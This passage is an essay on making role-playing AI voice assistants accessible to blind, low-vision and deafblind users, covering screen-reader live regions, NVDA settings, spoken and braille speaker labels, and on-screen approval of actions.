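The most direct remedy is for the app to leave captions out of the live region while its own voice is on. The text stays on the page, where the user can read it at any time. Short status messages can keep their own live region. The app can start announcing replies when the user mutes the assistant or asks for announcements. W3C warns that live regions can make an application too "chatty" and recommends testing with users to find the right amount.

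Live regions also cause a problem when a speaker label arrives late. An app might show a deaf reader the quack's words at once and add his name when it is ready, but a screen reader may then announce only the part that changed. The playwright would hear "Antibiotics cure the flu" and, some time later, just "quack doctor". W3C describes the same problem with a shopping cart that changes from "0 items" to "3 items" while the user hears only "three". The `aria-atomic` setting makes the screen reader repeat the whole message, which connects the label to the words but also plays the false claim again.

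Users have remedies of their own. NV Access' *NVDA 2026.1.1 User Guide* describes several, and each has a cost for somebody who wants to know when the quack is speaking:

- The Control key stops NVDA's speech immediately. In a live region, though, the next piece of caption may start it again.
- Another command turns off the announcement of new content in places such as chat histories. The user then has to go and look for a written role tag.
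- Audio ducking lowers the volume of other programs while NVDA speaks. Here it would turn down the assistant, and the wheeze with it.
- Sound split sends NVDA to one ear and every other program to the other. The two voices become easier to tell apart, but the user still has to follow both, and it is no help to somebody with hearing in only one ear.

The user can also silence one of the voices. If they mute the screen reader, they miss the written label. If they mute the assistant and let the screen reader read the captions, they miss the assistant's acting. A role marked only by a label or only by acting will therefore be unclear to some users, and developers can't know in advance which ones.

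People who read braille can avoid the choice. NVDA can run with speech off, and in one of its braille modes the display shows the text that would have been spoken. The playwright could then listen to the assistant while reading "[quack doctor]" in braille. This is probably the best arrangement, but many blind people don't read braille, and a display is expensive and has to be carried around.

### Marking the quack's turn in the sound

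Blind users who rely on the assistant's voice need the same spoken marks as a driver or a passenger who can't see the text. The table shows how much time four kinds of mark would add to speech at 170 words a minute, if each tone lasts a fifth of a second.

| Spoken mark | Example | Added time |
|---|---|---|
| Announcement | "The quack says" before the line | 1.1 seconds |
| Second voice | a wheezing voice for the quack | none |
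| Tone | one sound before the line and another after it | 0.4 seconds |
| Closing phrase | "End of scene" after the line | 1.1 seconds |

The announcement is the only one of these that names the character before he speaks, and nobody has to learn what it means. It makes this five-second turn about a fifth longer. Over ten separate lines, it would add more than ten seconds and become tiresome for the playwright. Listeners also can't easily speed it up. OpenAI says that users can ask ChatGPT to speak faster or slower but can't set a precise speed, whereas screen reader users can speed up written labels as much as they like.

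A second voice adds no time and marks the whole line. Screen readers already change voices to mark text. JAWS does so for text that an author has inserted or deleted, but according to Faulkner and Coleman it also announces "deletion" before the text and "end deletion" after it. A user on the WebAIM list recalled in 2020 that JAWS can change the pitch, or switch to another synthesiser, to mark formatting. These voices follow a fixed rule, unlike a wheeze that the assistant improvises for one scene, so a regular user can learn them.

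Listeners don't always recognise how a speaker means a line. In Mangla's test of telephone calls, they missed the intended cue more than a fifth of the time, even though they knew they were being tested and had a list of possible answers. A blind user who is cooking while the assistant talks has neither advantage and probably won't do better, which is a concern when the line is about medicine. The test didn't cover changes between characters, so it is only a rough guide to whether a user would notice the assistant speaking as the quack.

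Tones are quick, and people who use the NVDA screen reader are used to them. NVDA can beep for capital letters, play rising beeps as a task progresses, and use a sound instead of words when it switches between ways of reading a page. For spelling errors, it lets users choose speech, a sound or both, with speech as the default. But a visitor who hears a beep before "Antibiotics cure the flu" wouldn't know what it means, and even a regular user might mistake it for one of NVDA's own sounds.

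The closing phrase comes too late for anyone who acts on the line immediately, and a user who interrupts after "flu" never receives it. It is more useful at the end of a long scene, when the user is about to ask a real question, as with the village pharmacist and the cough.

In the radio play, it would be sensible for the assistant to announce the quack when he first appears, use an acted voice for all his lines, and say a short phrase when it returns as itself. This adds about two seconds to the scene, however many lines the quack has. The assistant could repeat the announcement after a long pause or before a claim that could hurt somebody. If the caption also has a written label, the app should keep the screen reader from announcing it in addition to the spoken one.

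But it shouldn't impose all this on everyone. A blind writer who works on scripts with the assistant every day may want only the tone, and may want to turn even that off during rehearsals.

### Noticing errors and giving approval

Two studies from 2026 help show what happens when a mark is missing or wrong. *Explainable AI for Blind and Low-Vision Users* found that participants adjusted their trust to the stakes. One said, "If it's medicine, I am not going to trust the AI 100%", and added that they would double-check. This is somewhat reassuring in the case of the quack, because such a user would be careful about medical advice even if the label were missing or wrong.

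The same participants often blamed themselves for the AI's less important mistakes, assuming that they had held the camera badly or that the light was poor. A blind person often has nothing to check a description against, so they can't tell whether the photo or the AI caused the error. Users might also blame themselves in a conversation with unmarked roles. If the assistant recommends antibiotics and then contradicts itself, the user may conclude that they misheard or phrased the request badly. This is a guess, since the errors in the study concerned pictures rather than voices, but it is a reason for an app to tell users what went wrong when it loses track of a role.

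*More Than Just Access* (2026) summarises earlier research in which blind and low-vision users preferred a back-and-forth exchange, where they could question and check an answer, to a one-time explanation. They also judged how far to rely on a system by how clearly it expressed its confidence. If an AI voice plays a quack convincingly, the quack's confident line may sound more reliable than the careful correction that follows.

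Given the preference for asking questions, an app could add to the spoken marks by letting the user ask, "Who said that?" The assistant could answer, "The quack did, and it isn't true." This takes extra time only when the user asks. But a user who never doubted the line won't ask, and the model might answer wrongly if its copy of the conversation doesn't match what played. The app could make the answer more reliable by keeping its own record of which character said which words.

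When an action in ChatGPT's Live option needs approval, such as one in a connected app, the user has to review it on the screen. OpenAI states that "spoken approval is not supported". A blind user who is talking to ChatGPT with the phone locked in a pocket has to take the phone out, unlock it and find the controls with the screen reader, possibly while the assistant is still talking.

There is still a good case for the rule. If a spoken "yes" were enough, the system might accept one from the television, or from a patient in the playwright's scene who agrees to buy the quack's pills. A screen prompt keeps the approval outside the performance, but it has to work properly with a screen reader. W3C points out that screen readers already announce a dialog that takes focus, so a developer who builds the prompt that way doesn't need a live region to announce it. The prompt should name the action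 in full, because the user may not remember which part of the conversation led to it.

### What a braille reader depends on

Many deafblind people have some sight or hearing, and large captions or an amplified voice may suit them. A person who uses neither sight nor hearing depends wholly on braille. Without the wheeze, the tone, the second voice, the colour or the indent, they have no other cue to reveal a mistake in the text. If an echo puts the quack's line under the label "You", a hearing playwright knows at once that they never said it to the assistant, but a deafblind colleague reading the transcript has only the label to go by.

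Formatting in braille has improved, but not enough to rely on. Prater (2020), in *text formatting for the blind*, found that NVDA was the only screen reader that could show emphasised text in braille. The current version of NVDA can show italics in two ways if the user has switched on font attributes in braille. By default, it uses braille's own signs for italics, provided the user's braille table supports them. It can instead show one tag where the italics start and another where they end.

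Each of those tags has an opening cell, a letter for the style and a closing cell, so a pair takes up six cells and shows only that the words are italic. The label "quack:" with a space after it takes up seven cells, just one more, and identifies the speaker.

Room is scarce because a braille display shows a single short line. On a display with 20 cells, "[quack doctor]" and a space use up 15 of them, and "Antibiotics" doesn't fit in the remaining five. NVDA can be told not to split words, and the first line would then hold the label and nothing else. With "quack: Antibiotics", the name and the first word fit together in 18 characters. (Capital letters need an extra cell, and contracted braille, which abbreviates common words and letter groups, changes the exact numbers.)

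A short label still has to warn the reader that the doctor isn't real. "Quack" is enough, but a character called Dr Finch would look like a real doctor, so "Finch, acted:" would be worth the extra braille cells. A code such as "Q:" saves space, but the reader has to remember what it stands for.

The label must come before the words it applies to. A braille reader moves through the characters in order, so they would take in the whole claim before reaching a name at the end of the line, which a sighted reader may notice first. The correction needs its own label for the same reason. Without "assistant:" in front of "That's false", the quack appears to contradict himself.

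Text that changes after it appears is a particular problem for braille readers. When ChatGPT reassigns its newest message to the other party, a sighted reader can see the change, but a braille reader may have already moved on, still believing the wrong party said it. It is safer to send each message to a braille display only when its words and labels are final, even if it arrives later.

Braille readers also need control over how long text stays on the display. The screen reader NVDA lets users decide whether its own messages disappear after a set time. If an app sends captions only as temporary announcements, the correction could be lost while the reader is still on the quack's line. The text should stay in the chat, where the reader can scroll back, and the assistant should wait for a reply rather than assume from a long silence that the user has nothing to add.

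Many deafblind people may be better off with a typed chat for their own conversations, because the reply is written as text rather than converted from speech. OpenAI also lets people type during a voice conversation, so a deafblind writer could work on the radio play with a hearing one. The hearing writer would hear the wheeze where the deafblind writer would read the word "quack" and a colon.
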